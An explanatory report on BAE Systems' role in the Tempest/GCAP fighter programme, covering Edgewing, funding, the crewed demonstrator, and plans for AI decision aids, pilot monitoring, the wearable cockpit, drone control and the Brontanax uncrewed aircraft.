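# BAE Systems in Tempest and the Global Combat Air Programme: plans for AI, autonomy and human control

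## What are Tempest, GCAP and Edgewing, and what does BAE Systems do in them?

Tempest is a British-led concept for a new combat aircraft, which the UK government and four defence companies presented in July 2018. In December 2022 it became part of the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), in which the United Kingdom, Japan and Italy are jointly developing a fighter that they want in service by 2035. Edgewing, a joint venture based in Reading, west of London, designs the aircraft. BAE Systems, Britain's largest defence manufacturer, has led the British industrial side from the start and now owns a third of Edgewing. People in Britain still often call the shared aircraft Tempest.

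BAE often talks about AI in combat aircraft, and it does so in more than one role. Readers need to know which organisation decides what before they can judge how much weight to give each statement.

### From Team Tempest to a treaty

The British government published its Combat Air Strategy at the Farnborough airshow in July 2018, out of concern about skills as much as aircraft. Britain had last flown a new crewed combat demonstrator in 1986, the experimental jet that led to the Eurofighter Typhoon, and an industry that goes that long without designing a new fighter starts to lose the people who know how. So the Ministry of Defence formed a partnership called Team Tempest. BAE led the team and was responsible for the airframe, Leonardo UK for the sensors and electronics, MBDA UK for the weapons, and Rolls-Royce for the engines and electrical power.

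In BAE Systems' *Team Tempest* (2026), the transcript of a press briefing at the 2026 Farnborough airshow, one manager from each company describes what eight years of work have produced. Leonardo has a flying laboratory for sensors, a converted Boeing 757 called Excalibur. MBDA has written algorithms that work out which response to a threat would best serve a mission and when to make it, and has tested them on the ground. It also wants to cut the time it takes to clear a weapon for use on an aircraft from years to 18 months, and hopes machine learning can help by analysing test results and drafting reports for the regulator. Rolls-Royce has worked on generating electricity inside the engine, because a fighter full of sensors needs a lot of electrical power as well as thrust.

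Tony Godbold, who runs BAE's part of the work, put the total investment since 2018 at more than £5 billion, alongside £800 million from industry. Both sums are for the UK's national programme, the Future Combat Air System (FCAS). France, Germany and Spain use the same name for a rival project, which often causes confusion.

Italy began working with Britain on Tempest in 2019. Japan had its own project, the F-X, led by Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, to replace its F-2 fighters from the mid-2030s. In December 2022 the three countries' prime ministers launched GCAP, which would merge the F-X with Tempest. In December 2023 the three governments signed a treaty in Tokyo that created the GCAP International Government Organisation (GIGO) to run the programme on their behalf. Its executive arm, the GCAP Agency, is the customer. It combines the three air forces' needs into one set of requirements and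 places the contracts.

### How Edgewing works, and what BAE gave up

The joint customer needed a single company to deal with, so BAE, Leonardo and Japan Aircraft Industrial Enhancement Co. agreed terms for one in December 2024, with each to hold 33.3%. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and the Japanese aerospace trade association had set up the Japanese firm for this purpose. The partners launched the new company, Edgewing, on 20 June 2025. In its launch announcement, Edgewing (2025) said it was accountable for designing and developing the aircraft and would be the design authority throughout the aircraft's life, which the partners expect to last beyond 2070.

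Design authority is the most important power here. The organisation that holds it is responsible for the design being safe and sound, and nobody may change the aircraft without its approval. Because the aircraft's behaviour depends on software, that approval extends to decades of software updates, including any to software that uses AI.

Edgewing's founders plan for it to subcontract manufacture and final assembly to BAE, Leonardo, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and the wider supply chain, while separate three-nation consortia handle the electronics and the engines. The location of final assembly is still under discussion, at least for Japan. The South China Morning Post's *Japan, UK, Italy eye Japanese factory to build fighter jet* (2026) reports that the partners were considering a factory there in July 2026.

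Edgewing's staff come largely from its owners. West (2026) reported in *Edgewing opens first GCAP engineering site in Turin* that the first engineers at the Italian site, which opened in October 2026, were on loan from the three partner companies, and that some had moved from Japan with their families. British and Japanese sites are due to open within months, and all three will have the same role.

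In 2018 BAE led a national team with one government as its customer, but it is now one of three equal owners of Edgewing, whose customer, GIGO, is an agency that answers to three governments. Edgewing's headquarters is in Britain, but its first chief executive, Marco Zoff, came from Leonardo, and Masami Oka of Japan was running GIGO when the company launched. BAE still has a lot of influence through its engineers inside Edgewing and whatever it builds under subcontract, but it cannot decide alone what the aircraft will do.

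When someone from BAE describes an AI system for a future cockpit, they could be talking about the company's own research, work that the British defence ministry pays for under the national programme, or the shared fighter. Only the three governments can make such a system a GCAP requirement, which Edgewing then has to design into the aircraft. The British companies seem to see it the same way. At the Farnborough briefing, Andrew Howard of Leonardo UK said that sensors his company has been developing for six years would start to move into GCAP after a period of test flying.

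Edgewing has said little publicly about AI. According to its description, as reported by West, the fighter will have AI support for its pilots and will direct drones and other assets as a "flying team captain". This description is closer to the shared programme than anything BAE publishes under its own name, but it is a company's account of an aircraft still in design, and it does not specify what the AI support consists of or how much a pilot may hand over to it.

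### Money, schedule and new members

GCAP nearly ran out of money in the first half of 2026. Britain had promised to set out its spending in a Defence Investment Plan, but the plan was late. To keep engineers working, the partners gave industry a £686 million stop-gap contract in April that ran only to 30 June. *Multibillion-dollar contract secures 'major step forward' for GCAP fighter jet* (Kington, 2026) reports that Britain published its plan the day the stop-gap expired, with £8.6 billion for the programme over four years instead of the expected £6 billion. Three days later, the three nations announced an 18-month, £4.6 billion contract with Edgewing to cover the rest of the concept and assessment phase and further detailed design.

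The new July contract pays only modestly more per month than the stop-gap did. It pays about £256 million a month, compared with about £229 million if the stop-gap covered three months of work. The new contract runs only to around the start of 2028, when the partners will need another.

Japan took the delay badly because it has the least room for delay of the partners. It wants its new fighter by 2035, roughly when its F-2s start to need replacing. Kington reported that Japan's prime minister was said to have threatened to call off a visit to Britain ahead of the G7 summit in June unless the British government promised the money.

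The 2035 date still stood in November 2026, but the group of countries involved was changing. Canada, which was looking for defence ties beyond the United States, became the programme's first observer on 22 July (Dominguez, 2026, *Canada becomes first observer to British-Italian-Japanese GCAP fighter project*). Whether Germany will join is a bigger question. Its project with France and Spain broke down in June, and it needs another route to a new fighter. According to Großwald's *Burnham Offers Germany a Route Into GCAP With Italy and Japan* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham signalled on 8 October that Britain was open to German participation, and Germany agreed to explore the idea without committing itself.

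The *Financial Times* reported on 14 November that Italy opposed Germany's entry as an equal partner, according to *Italy Backs Germany's GCAP Full Membership Ambitions* (D'Urso, 2026). The Italian defence ministry called this "entirely misleading". It confirmed that it had proposed observer status for Germany, but as a quick first step towards full membership that would let information sharing begin at once. As of 16 November, the conditions were still to be negotiated. The *Financial Times* also noted a concern that adding a partner at this stage would disrupt the division of work and delay the aircraft. As a full partner, Germany would presumably want a German company in Edgewing, and it is hard to see how BAE could then keep its full one-third share.

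BAE announced on 18 November that it might cut up to 1,070 British jobs in its head office and its air division, which employs about 30,600 people, according to Morningstar's *BAE Systems Weighs More Than 1,000 Job Cuts to Boost Competitiveness* (2026). The cuts would not affect shop-floor manufacturing staff or early-career trainees. BAE gave competitiveness as the reason and did not connect the cuts with GCAP.

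### The crewed demonstrator

While Edgewing designs the shared fighter, BAE is building a different aircraft in the north-west of England. This crewed, supersonic jet is called the Future Combat Air Demonstrator, according to Aviation Week's *BAE Combat Air Demonstrator Progresses Critical GCAP De-Risk Efforts*. It belongs to the British national programme, which received a further £708 million contract in July 2026 to continue this and related work. The jet will never enter service, but it lets engineers try new methods of design, manufacture and certification on a real stealthy aircraft, and make mistakes, before the GCAP fighter depends on those methods.

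In July 2026, Godbold said engineers had designed more than 11,500 parts and released them for manufacture, about 90% of the aircraft by weight, and factories had made more than half of them. BAE was building the three fuselage sections at Samlesbury and the wings and fins at Warton. It planned to join the fuselage sections by the end of 2026 and assemble the whole aircraft in 2027. The wing panels are the largest and most complex carbon-fibre panels the company has made, because the shape has to be hard to detect by radar. BAE is also making spare wings and fins so that it can put one of each through structural tests.

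The demonstrator's engines are two EJ200s, the model that powers the Typhoon. In a Typhoon the engine sits close to the open air, but in the demonstrator it sits behind a long duct, as engines in stealthy aircraft tend to, so the air reaches it differently. Phil Townley of Rolls-Royce said that his engineers had adjusted the control software so that the engine runs as if it were still in a Typhoon, where it is known to be stable.

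Godbold also told reporters that "we're actually flying this aircraft now", with more than 300 hours of experience, but those hours come from a rig on the ground, and the aircraft itself has not flown. Engineers model the flight controls, and a program automatically turns the models into code. The code runs on the same type of computer the aircraft will use and drives real actuators, the devices that move the control surfaces. The rig is much more useful than a desktop simulation because it includes flight-standard hardware and lets engineers find faults long before the first flight. Nothing in Godbold's account of the rig concerns AI; the software keeps the jet stable and makes it respond to the pilot.

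BAE plans to switch on the aircraft's power around the middle of 2027, then run the engines on the ground and carry out taxi trials. It expects to have the jet ready by the end of that year and to begin flight tests in early 2028. When the government announced the demonstrator in July 2022, it spoke of a first flight within five years, so the plan is now some months behind. Neither BAE nor the ministry has ever taken an entirely new fast jet through Britain's current military airworthiness rules. Godbold expected both to learn from doing so, and certification may be where they learn the most. MBDA hopes to use the later flights to release weapons at supersonic speed and check its computer models against the results.

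### Sixth generation, autonomy and the loop

People in the programme call the GCAP aircraft a sixth-generation fighter. The term has no official definition, and manufacturers like it because it makes earlier aircraft seem outdated. The Typhoon is usually counted as fourth-generation and the F-35, with its stealth and fused sensor picture, as fifth-generation. "Sixth-generation" roughly means an aircraft that adds longer range, far more computing and electrical power, software that its owners can update quickly, and the ability to direct uncrewed aircraft alongside it. Such an aircraft may still have a pilot on board, as the GCAP fighter will.

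Autonomy is how much a machine does without a person telling it to, while AI is how the machine works out what to do, and now mostly means software that has learned from data. A system can have either without the other. Some F-16s carry a system that takes over the controls and pulls the jet up when it is about to hit the ground with the pilot unconscious or distracted. It acts without waiting for permission, so it is highly autonomous for those few seconds, but it runs on terrain maps and fixed rules. A program that has learned to recognise types of aircraft from radar returns and labels them on a pilot's screen uses AI but has almost no autonomy. The industry calls this decision support, meaning that the software sorts information and may suggest an action, but a person makes the choice.

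The person's role is usually described as "in the loop" or "on the loop". With a human in the loop, the machine cannot take a given action until someone approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts without waiting for approval, but someone supervises and can stop it. The difference is greatest when events move fast. If nobody responds, an in-the-loop system does nothing, while an on-the-loop system continues, so a supervisor with two seconds to react and poor information may have only nominal control. In-the-loop control can also become nominal if an operator approves every action the system recommends.

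"In the loop" and "on the loop" each describe human control of a single function, so neither should be applied to an entire aircraft. An uncrewed jet might choose its own route with a person on the loop and still need a person in the loop before it fires. Engineers also use the words in another sense. When Chris Allard of MBDA told the Farnborough briefing that his company had tested its algorithms with "an operator in the loop", he most likely meant that a human took part in the trial. That is ordinary practice in simulation and does not show who would authorise a shot in combat.

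## What is AI meant to do in the cockpit and the sensors?

A fighter's sensors collect far more data than a pilot could look at. Software has to clean up the signals, work out which of them come from the same object, pick out what matters and show it to the pilot in time to be useful. BAE and its partners want AI to help with much of this work. Leonardo is responsible for the sensors, while BAE's own AI research is mostly about what the cockpit shows and which tasks the aircraft could take over from the pilot.

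### Leonardo's sensors

Leonardo UK said in October 2020 that it was developing a radar, the Multi-Function Radio Frequency System, that would provide more than 10,000 times as much data as existing systems. Rolls-Royce's copy of a joint Team Tempest announcement, *Latest UK technology revealed for a ground-breaking combat aircraft*, compares the flow of data to the internet traffic of a city the size of Edinburgh. Leonardo intends the system to do more than ordinary radar does. By October 2020, it had built complete subsystems and tested them at its Edinburgh site.

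The number measures the quantity of data, so it is a poor guide to how well the radar works. Leonardo did not name the existing systems, and a radar with 10,000 times the data will not have 10,000 times the range. Older radars combine the signals from their many small antennas before digitising them. An all-digital radar digitises them much earlier, so it gets far more data from the same patch of sky. Software may then find faint echoes that an older radar would miss, but it also has far more noise to discard.

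The partners expect much of the benefit to come from combining the radar with other sensors, known as sensor fusion. A radar measures distance well, an infrared camera measures direction precisely without revealing the aircraft, and a radio receiver may recognise the type of radar another aircraft is using. Fusion software compares the sensors' data and estimates whether they come from one object. If so, it shows the pilot a single symbol with a position, a speed and a probable identity. According to an undated page on the RAF website, Tempest would cross-check its sensors automatically and also draw on data from other aircraft. If the software mistakenly merges two aircraft flying close together, the pilot sees only one, and the error carries into every later program that uses the fused picture.

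It is unclear how much of this needs AI. Engineers have fused sensor data with ordinary statistics for decades, and in its 2026 announcements about these sensors, Leonardo describes fusion and computing power but doesn't mention machine learning. Machine learning would probably help most with recognition, because nobody can write down in advance what every aircraft looks like from every angle.

### What Excalibur has tested

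So far, flights of Excalibur, Leonardo's airborne laboratory, have tested the aircraft, not its sensors. The aircraft is a Boeing 757 that the British company 2Excel owns, operates and has rebuilt in stages. By December 2024, test flights had cleared the large pods on its sides and belly, according to The Aviationist's *GCAP Testbed Boeing 757 'Excalibur' Completes First Modification Phase* (2024). Unofficial photographs from February 2026 showed that it also had a fighter's nose. Leonardo had not said whether any sensors were on board, as Jennings reported in *Excalibur testbed flies with Tempest modifications* for the defence publisher Janes.

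At the Farnborough airshow in July, Andrew Howard of Leonardo UK said the Excalibur test aircraft was complete but still flying essentially empty, according to the BAE Systems transcript. The flights had checked its performance, the computer models of its aerodynamics and the instruments that measure the air around it. Leonardo's *Major milestone for UK's Excalibur Flight Test Aircraft* (2026) lists noise tests and flights in icy conditions as the next steps, with the sensors and communications equipment to follow over three years.

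Excalibur will carry systems including electronic warfare, communications and infrared equipment, with more complex ones such as the radar to follow, according to Leonardo's *From concept to capability* (2026). It will first carry equipment from the British national programme. Leonardo expects to upgrade the aircraft again in the early 2030s, only a few years before the fighter is due in service, to test the systems that GCAP will use.

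Howard said the flights matter because computer models can predict most of how a sensor will perform, but fusion needs the few per cent they miss. Engineers will therefore sit in Excalibur's cabin and adjust the sensors during flight. Janes reported in September 2025 that Italy and Japan plan to contribute a similar test aircraft.

A consortium called GCAP Electronics Evolution is responsible for the shared fighter's sensors. Its members are Leonardo's Italian and British companies, Italy's ELT Group and Japan's Mitsubishi Electric. BAE is not a member, but it has a say over the sensors through its one-third stake in Edgewing, the consortium's customer. In September 2026 Edgewing gave the consortium an 18-month contract to develop the sensing and communications systems further, according to WebWire's *GCAP Electronics Evolution receives contract to deliver sensing and communications capability*.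 These systems also cover "non-kinetic effects", such as jamming, which interfere with an enemy without hitting anything. The suppliers will spend this phase turning concepts into technology demonstrations, according to Aviation Week's *GCAP Sensor, Engine Partners Set Eyes On Tech Maturation*, so detailed design is still ahead.

### The virtual co-pilot

More data can make a pilot's job harder. In *Future cockpits*, an article for the Royal Aeronautical Society, Eden recounts that early in the Typhoon's service, senior RAF pilots described "helmet fires", in which the jet's data overwhelmed pilots trying to fly and fight at the same time. Better displays and training reduced the problem, but Jacob Greene, a human factors engineer at BAE, told Eden that overload was still "a real threat" as sensors improved. The pilot of a future fighter may also be directing drones.

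BAE's main idea for helping the pilot is a virtual co-pilot. It would monitor the aircraft, the mission and signs of how the pilot is coping. It would present the information that matters and take over some tasks when the pilot had too much to do, so that the pilot could concentrate on the core of the mission. Suzy Broadbent, a human factors manager at BAE, told The Engineer, a British trade magazine, that her team was still asking what form it should take, perhaps an avatar in the cockpit or something like a social media feed. She wanted pilots to communicate with it as smoothly as they do with a human navigator, and she asked how engineers could build that kind of trust.

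None of these accounts lists the tasks the software would take over. The choice matters because deciding which of six approaching aircraft the pilot should look at first affects the fighting much more directly than retuning a radio does.

In September 2018 Jean Page, a lead technologist at BAE, described using eye tracking to infer what a pilot was trying to do, so that software could help without waiting for an instruction. She did not want the software to ask for the pilot's approval every time, because pilots would soon find that irritating (BAE Systems, 2018). But she said it was essential that the pilot could always see what task the system was performing.

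For the tasks she was discussing, Page was in effect describing a human on the loop, provided that the pilot could step in. This is sensible for small tasks, since a pilot who had to approve each one would save little effort. But she was talking about reducing workload and did not mention weapons, so her remark does not show who would authorise a shot.

Showing the pilot what the software is doing may be difficult, because the assistant would step in when the pilot was overloaded and least likely to notice a message. Greene told Eden that people under heavy stress can fail to hear audio warnings. BAE has tried haptic gaming vests, which press or vibrate against the body, as another way to get a pilot's attention. Guessing a pilot's goals from their gaze is also uncertain, because people look at things for many reasons, including surprise.

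### Measuring the pilot's workload

An assistant that takes over when a pilot is struggling needs a way to detect the struggle. BAE's researchers have measured heart rate, breathing, sweat on the skin, eye movements and the brain's electrical activity, according to BAE Systems' *The Pilot making the most out of the cockpit* (2023). They work with Yashar Moshfeghi, a machine learning specialist at the University of Strathclyde, on algorithms that turn these measurements into an estimate of workload. The pilot only has to wear the sensors. The company found that the algorithms worked better when tuned to each person, especially for brain signals.

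*On Error Classification from Physiological Signals within Airborne Environment* (McGuire and Moshfeghi, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of such sensors in flight. The researchers tried to detect mistakes, a narrower aim than measuring workload. They recruited nine commercial pilots through BAE and flew them in a Diamond DA-42, a light twin-engined aeroplane. A safety pilot flew while each participant used a tablet fixed to the cockpit window to track convoys from radio messages, classify ground targets and acknowledge warnings within five seconds. The tablet logged every mistake. Participants did the tasks on the ground, in level flight and in spirals at twice the normal force of gravity.

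The researchers then trained software to tell one-second stretches of data with a mistake from stretches without one. Using brain signals, it was right about 88% of the time in the air and 89% on the ground. Eye tracking reached 82.5%, but only four pilots could provide the data. Heart signals gave 51.5%, about the same as guessing. When the researchers tested the brain-signal software on a pilot whose data had not been used to train it, accuracy fell only to about 87%, so detecting mistakes may need less tuning to each pilot than BAE found for detecting workload.

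These results look good for a noisy aeroplane, but they are not good enough for a useful cockpit warning. The test data held equal numbers of seconds with and without mistakes, whereas in real flying most seconds contain no mistake. At the study's error rates, the software would wrongly flag about 12% of the seconds without a mistake, so a pilot who made one mistake a minute would also get about seven false alarms a minute. The participants wore electrodes with wet gel and were not flying the aircraft. A Typhoon pilot can face forces of up to nine times gravity. Changing light, glare and differences between people also make eye tracking difficult, according to *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit*, a review of head-worn sensors.

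### Choosing a response and avoiding missiles

MBDA calls its algorithms for responding to threats "effects optimisation". The software uses data from the aircraft's sensors and mission systems to recommend how and when to respond. Putting the mission first might mean saving a missile for a later, more dangerous target. MBDA has tested the software with a human operator in its laboratory at Stevenage, north of London, and has also studied its likely benefits. Chris Allard of MBDA did not say what the operator could change or refuse, so the pilot's role is still unclear. He mentioned AI and machine learning only as ways to speed up weapon testing and its paperwork. The effects software may use them too, but he described it only as algorithms. MBDA, in which BAE held a 37.5% stake in 2020, leads this work.

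BAE is more directly involved in trials of Rattlesnaq, a decision aid from the Swedish company Avioniq. Rattlesnaq is for combat beyond visual range, where pilots fire missiles at aircraft they cannot see. It combines information about threats with models of how enemy missiles fly, and continuously draws a boundary around the airspace where the pilot can stay out of their reach. The pilot still flies the aircraft and decides whether to cross the boundary. Paul Smith, a former Typhoon pilot who works on BAE's Typhoon strategy, told Jennings that pilots used to make these calculations in their heads, using complicated rules of thumb while turning hard (*BAE Systems, Avioniq trial Rattlesnaq AI on Eurofighter Typhoon*, 2025).

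Smith's comparison makes a good case for the tool, because computers are much better than people at this kind of calculation. Avioniq's chief executive, Mikael Grev, calls the method "verifiable AI" and says that others can independently check what it tells pilots, according to ADS's *BAE Systems trialling Avioniq's decision aid tech on Typhoon* (2025). But checking the calculation does not check the missile model it relies on, so if an enemy missile flies further than Avioniq's engineers believe, the software will consistently draw the boundary in the wrong place.

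As of June 2025 the Typhoon trials had taken place only in a simulator at Warton, though Avioniq's Rattlesnaq was already part of an unnamed Western combat aircraft, according to Osborne in *Avioniq Pilot Aid Maps Missile Threats To Boost Fighter Survivability*. Molinelli (2025), in *BAE Systems and Avioniq AB together to bring Artificial Intelligence on TYPHOON*, called BAE's project more modest than one by Saab and the defence AI company Helsing, whose software had by then flown a Gripen fighter three times with a safety pilot on board. The comparison is fair on autonomy, but the projects have different purposes, since BAE was testing software that advises the pilot and Saab was testing software that flies the aircraft in the pilot's place.

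### The wearable cockpit, from 2017 to 2026

BAE has spent years on the idea of showing all this information inside the pilot's helmet. It unveiled its "wearable cockpit" in September 2017. According to BAE Systems (2017), a helmet would replace most or all of the physical displays and controls with virtual ones projected in front of the pilot's eyes. Pilots could rearrange the virtual ones to suit a mission, and engineers could upgrade the cockpit by changing software. BAE built the concept around its Striker II helmet display and began exploring control by voice, gesture and touch. In 2018 it added eye tracking, so that the pilot would highlight a virtual button by looking at it and then press it with a gesture.

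The joint announcement of October 2020 went further, saying that BAE's engineers had begun flight tests of wearable cockpit concepts, but the RAF's undated page says that flight trials of the projected cockpit and virtual assistants are still being planned. The only equipment that the 2020 announcement specifically says was flown is pilot-monitoring equipment, including eye tracking, which BAE's test pilots were trying out in a Typhoon. The announcement does not describe anyone flying with virtual controls in place of real ones, which makes the two accounts easier to reconcile.

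So BAE flew tools for studying the pilot, but probably had not flown the projected cockpit itself. It appears not to have published results from the Typhoon flights. Eden's article must be later than the announcement, because it mentions a film from 2022. It describes researchers still working out how well the monitoring equipment works under vibration and changing g-forces.

BAE's cockpit plans had also become less radical by then. The cockpit on the RAF page would have no physical dials or screens, but Greene described a large display panel alongside the helmet. He expected pilots to keep the usual buttons on the throttle and stick, one of which might confirm a choice made by eye. These would give a pilot a backup if the helmet failed. Requiring a button press would also keep the aircraft from responding to every glance.

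The latest version of the helmet is Project Intuity, which BAE showed at Farnborough in July 2026. It uses data about the battle and the direction of the pilot's head to show a filtered picture on the visor and play sounds that seem to come from particular directions. The pilot then decides what to do. BAE Systems' *Project Intuity demonstrator* claims that the helmet has twice the display area of current helmets and weighs much less, but BAE has not published detailed specifications. BAE also plans for the helmet to direct the pilot's attention to uncrewed aircraft.

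The Intuity helmet is a testbed made of replaceable parts, and BAE still wants to explore features including eye tracking on it, according to BAE Systems' *Future of fighter pilot helmet technology to be unveiled at Farnborough* (2026). Progress on eye tracking has been slow, as the company was already promoting it in 2018. The helmet comes from BAE's electronics business in Rochester, Kent, whereas the 2017 concept came from engineers at Warton. Jennings (2026), in *BAE Systems showcases future pilot helmet technology for sixth-generation combat aircraft*, mentioned GCAP as an example of a programme that might use such a helmet. BAE had not linked Intuity to a particular programme or said when it would enter service, according to Navy Times' *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen* (2026).

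The Striker II helmet is much closer to use. The Ministry of Defence gave BAE £40 million in 2023 to develop it further for the Typhoon, and the RAF planned to bring it into service in 2027–28, according to *MoD awards Striker II HMD contract for Typhoon* (Jennings, 2023). The first part of the wearable cockpit to reach squadrons will therefore probably be this improved helmet, used in an ordinary cockpit.

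### Pyramid: software that can move between aircraft

Each type of military aircraft usually has its own software, so a program written for one will not run on another. Pyramid, a Ministry of Defence programme, is meant to fix this with a common design for mission software, which Tempest was set to use. The design divides the software into components with agreed connections between them, so engineers can replace one component without rewriting the rest, or reuse it on another aircraft that follows the same design. Jennings reports in *UK reveals Pyramid programme to rapidly reconfigure software across multiple aircraft types* that the ministry wants upgrades to be simpler, cheaper and quicker.

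Pyramid, which is not itself AI, could affect how easily engineers can add AI to the aircraft and how often they can change it. They might move a decision aid that worked well on a Typhoon to the new fighter, and could replace a poor one without changing the rest of the mission system. They would still have to retest any aid they moved, because software that has learned from one aircraft's sensors may behave differently with another's, even when it connects correctly. Pyramid is a British design, so Italy and Japan would have to accept it before it could influence the shared fighter's design.

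Tempest will need millions of lines of code, and BAE Systems' *UK scientists, engineers and innovators collaborate to accelerate future combat aircraft* (2023) calls software "a big delivery risk". By then, the Team Tempest partners had funded research into software reuse and trusted AI, and had commissioned further work from British universities on making the code more robust.

By late 2026 the technologies had reached these stages:

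| Technology | Owner or lead | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Function Radio Frequency System | Leonardo UK | Ground tests of subsystems; flights on Excalibur planned |
| GCAP sensing and communications | GCAP Electronics Evolution | Concept, moving to demonstrations |
| Excalibur | Leonardo UK and 2Excel | Flight, without the new sensors as of July 2026 |
| Virtual co-pilot | BAE | Concept |
| Workload monitoring | BAE, with Strathclyde | Research flights in a Typhoon and a light aircraft |
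| Effects optimisation | MBDA UK | Laboratory tests with an operator |
| Rattlesnaq on Typhoon | Avioniq, with BAE | Simulator, as of June 2025 |
| Wearable cockpit | BAE | Concept; only pilot monitoring named as flown |
| Project Intuity | BAE | Ground demonstrator |
| Pyramid | Ministry of Defence | Software design standard |

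## How would a fighter pilot direct uncrewed aircraft, and what has BAE built?

BAE's engineers are redesigning the cockpit partly because future fighter pilots may have to lead uncrewed aircraft into combat. Air forces call these drones collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) or loyal wingmen. BAE has built one, Brontanax, which should fly in 2027, and has used simulators to work out how a Typhoon pilot might command several drones at once.

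### Why air forces want uncrewed companions

Fighters cost so much that air forces can afford few of them, and commanders hesitate to risk them. An uncrewed aircraft could carry extra missiles and sensors for less money and fly closer to the enemy. At a Farnborough airshow briefing transcribed in Baulkwill's *The rapid evolution of Typhoon* (2026), BAE test pilot Andrew Mallery-Blythe called a Typhoon a strategic asset and a drone a tactical one. He explained that nobody wants to lose either, but a commander can take more risk with the drone.

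James Gavin, who works at the Ministry of Defence on getting new technology into service, wants 20% of the armed forces' equipment to be high-end and crewed, 40% to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders can accept losing some, and 40% to be disposable. He backs this mix in *Innovators*, a BAE Systems research magazine.

Wes Streeting, who had just become Defence Secretary, set out the RAF's aims for the drones in his *keynote speech at AGF Defence Summit* in July 2026. They would fly five at a time, 500 miles ahead of the Typhoon pilots controlling them, at a fifth of a Typhoon's price. The distance is the hardest aim to meet, because the Earth's curvature limits direct radio contact between two aircraft at 40,000 feet to about 500 miles. The pilot would need relay aircraft or satellites, or drones that could carry on without instructions.

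### Setting a goal instead of flying the drone

For years, the RAF flew each of its Reaper drones with a crew on the ground, over a satellite link. A fighter pilot could not fly even one drone this way while also flying a jet. BAE's alternative is goal-based autonomy, in which the pilot sets an aim and some limits, such as an area to search and a line not to cross. The drones' software then plans the routes, divides up the work and changes the plan if something goes wrong.

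This also reduces radio traffic, which an enemy could jam or use to find the aircraft. But the pilot knows less about what each drone is doing, and has to trust the software to interpret the goal as intended.

BAE tried out the idea with QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, in Project HERA at BAE's Warton site, while Ministry of Defence officials watched. BAE Systems' *Crewed and uncrewed aircraft come together for synthetic demonstration* (2025) lists the main aircraft, all simulated, as a Typhoon, a swarm of QinetiQ Banshees and a Malloy T-150. The Banshee is a small drone that armed forces normally use as a target. The T-150, made by BAE's subsidiary Malloy Aeronautics, has eight rotors and lifts 68 kg. Several armed forces already use it, mainly to carry supplies, according to Gregory (2026), in *FalconWorks*.

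*Innovators* has a fuller account of what appears to be the same trial. The Typhoon stayed out of reach of enemy air defences and acted as the command post. It sent a first group of drones to look for a target. When they found it, they reported it to the cockpit over Link 16, a data link that NATO aircraft use. The pilot then used a new, simpler display to authorise a strike by a second group, which attacked the target with jamming and weapons. QinetiQ's AXIOM software acted as the "autonomous brain" of the smaller drones, while two separate rule-checking programs kept all the drones within the mission's limits. BAE supplied the cockpit and the simulated world.

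No aircraft flew in the trial. It is reasonable evidence that the companies' software can exchange the right messages and that a pilot can issue the orders, but weaker evidence about combat, where the link may fail and the enemy reacts. BAE said that the approach significantly reduces the pilot's mental burden, but it gave no measurements of workload and did not say how many times the mission was run or how often it failed. A slow cargo drone and a target drone are also unusual escorts for a Typhoon, though QinetiQ saw the ability to combine such different aircraft as part of the purpose.

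In *BAE Systems, QinetiQ test Eurofighter's control of UAVs*, Jennings expected real-world tests in 2026. BAE had said only that it hoped for live trials, depending on talks with customers, and in *Innovators* it still describes live flight as its next goal. QinetiQ had already run a similar trial without BAE or a Typhoon. Janes (2024) reported in April that a crewed BAe 146, an airliner converted for test work, had given tasks in flight to a real Banshee drone at Boscombe Down in southern England, in a trial that also included several simulated Banshees.

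### The kill box

BAE's more recent simulator work involves larger drones that carry air-to-air missiles. Jennings (2026) reports in *BAE Systems concepting Eurofighter control of CCAs for LTE* that Mallery-Blythe demonstrated it to journalists at Warton in June 2026. He flew a Typhoon simulator with one large display instead of the current three. The single display is part of an upgrade that BAE and its partners are developing for the real aircraft.

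At Farnborough a month later, he described a scenario with two Typhoons and four drones off the east coast of Scotland. Before the hostile aircraft reach an area, the pilot marks it on the display with a rectangle, which BAE calls a kill box. The pilot then presses an on-screen button to authorise the drones to engage anything that enters. In the snapshot he showed, the drones had just started to fire. They were less than half as far from the enemy as the Typhoons, which were about 114 miles away. He assumed that was too far for the Typhoons' Meteor missiles.

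In the HERA trial, the pilot approved a strike on a target that the drones had already found, whereas with a kill box the pilot approves an area in advance and the drones attack whatever flies into it. This saves the pilot a lot of work, which was BAE's aim. Mallery-Blythe called the kill box one of several methods the company was exploring, and it exists only as a concept in a simulator.

### Brontanax

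BAE unveiled its Brontanax drone at Farnborough on 22 July 2026, showing a full-scale model while the real aircraft stayed at Warton. Brontanax is about the size of BAE's Hawk trainer, which is around 41 feet long with a 33-foot wingspan, according to TWZ's *Brontanax Fighter Drone Is The UK's Big Leap Into Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2026). Inside Unmanned Systems' *BAE Bets on Sovereignty, Unveils Brontanax Loyal Wingman to British Military* gives its weight as about five tonnes. Its shape should make it hard to detect by radar, though TWZ doubted it would match the stealthiest designs.

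BAE intends the aircraft for electronic warfare and for strikes on air and ground targets. Its executives said the internal weapons bay suits every weapon the RAF has in service, according to Breaking Defense's *BAE unveils Brontanax, a UK-designed CCA drone*. Inside Unmanned Systems reported one exception, the five-metre Storm Shadow cruise missile. The bay has room for the Meteor, the missile in the kill-box scenario.

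Either a Typhoon pilot or a mission commander on the ground could direct Brontanax. BAE's brochure *Unleashing the power of Combat Air* (2026) lists "goal based autonomy" among the aircraft's features, and the control system reportedly follows the Pyramid software standard. BAE has said a good deal about the airframe, but TWZ noted that the company had given no details of the autonomy system or of how much the aircraft could do without a person.

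FalconWorks, BAE's research and rapid-prototyping arm, began work on the concept in 2022. More than 500 employees and 75 other companies have since worked on the aircraft. It has never flown, so it is still a prototype, and nobody outside BAE can yet check its performance. BAE's managers disagree on what to call it, though they evidently want buyers to see it as a product. Dave Holmes, who runs FalconWorks, described it as a "pre-production prototype" but said it was not a demonstrator, because BAE had set up the work with a production line in mind. Sir Gerry Mayhew, the company's senior military adviser, said it was not a prototype but "an operational platform".

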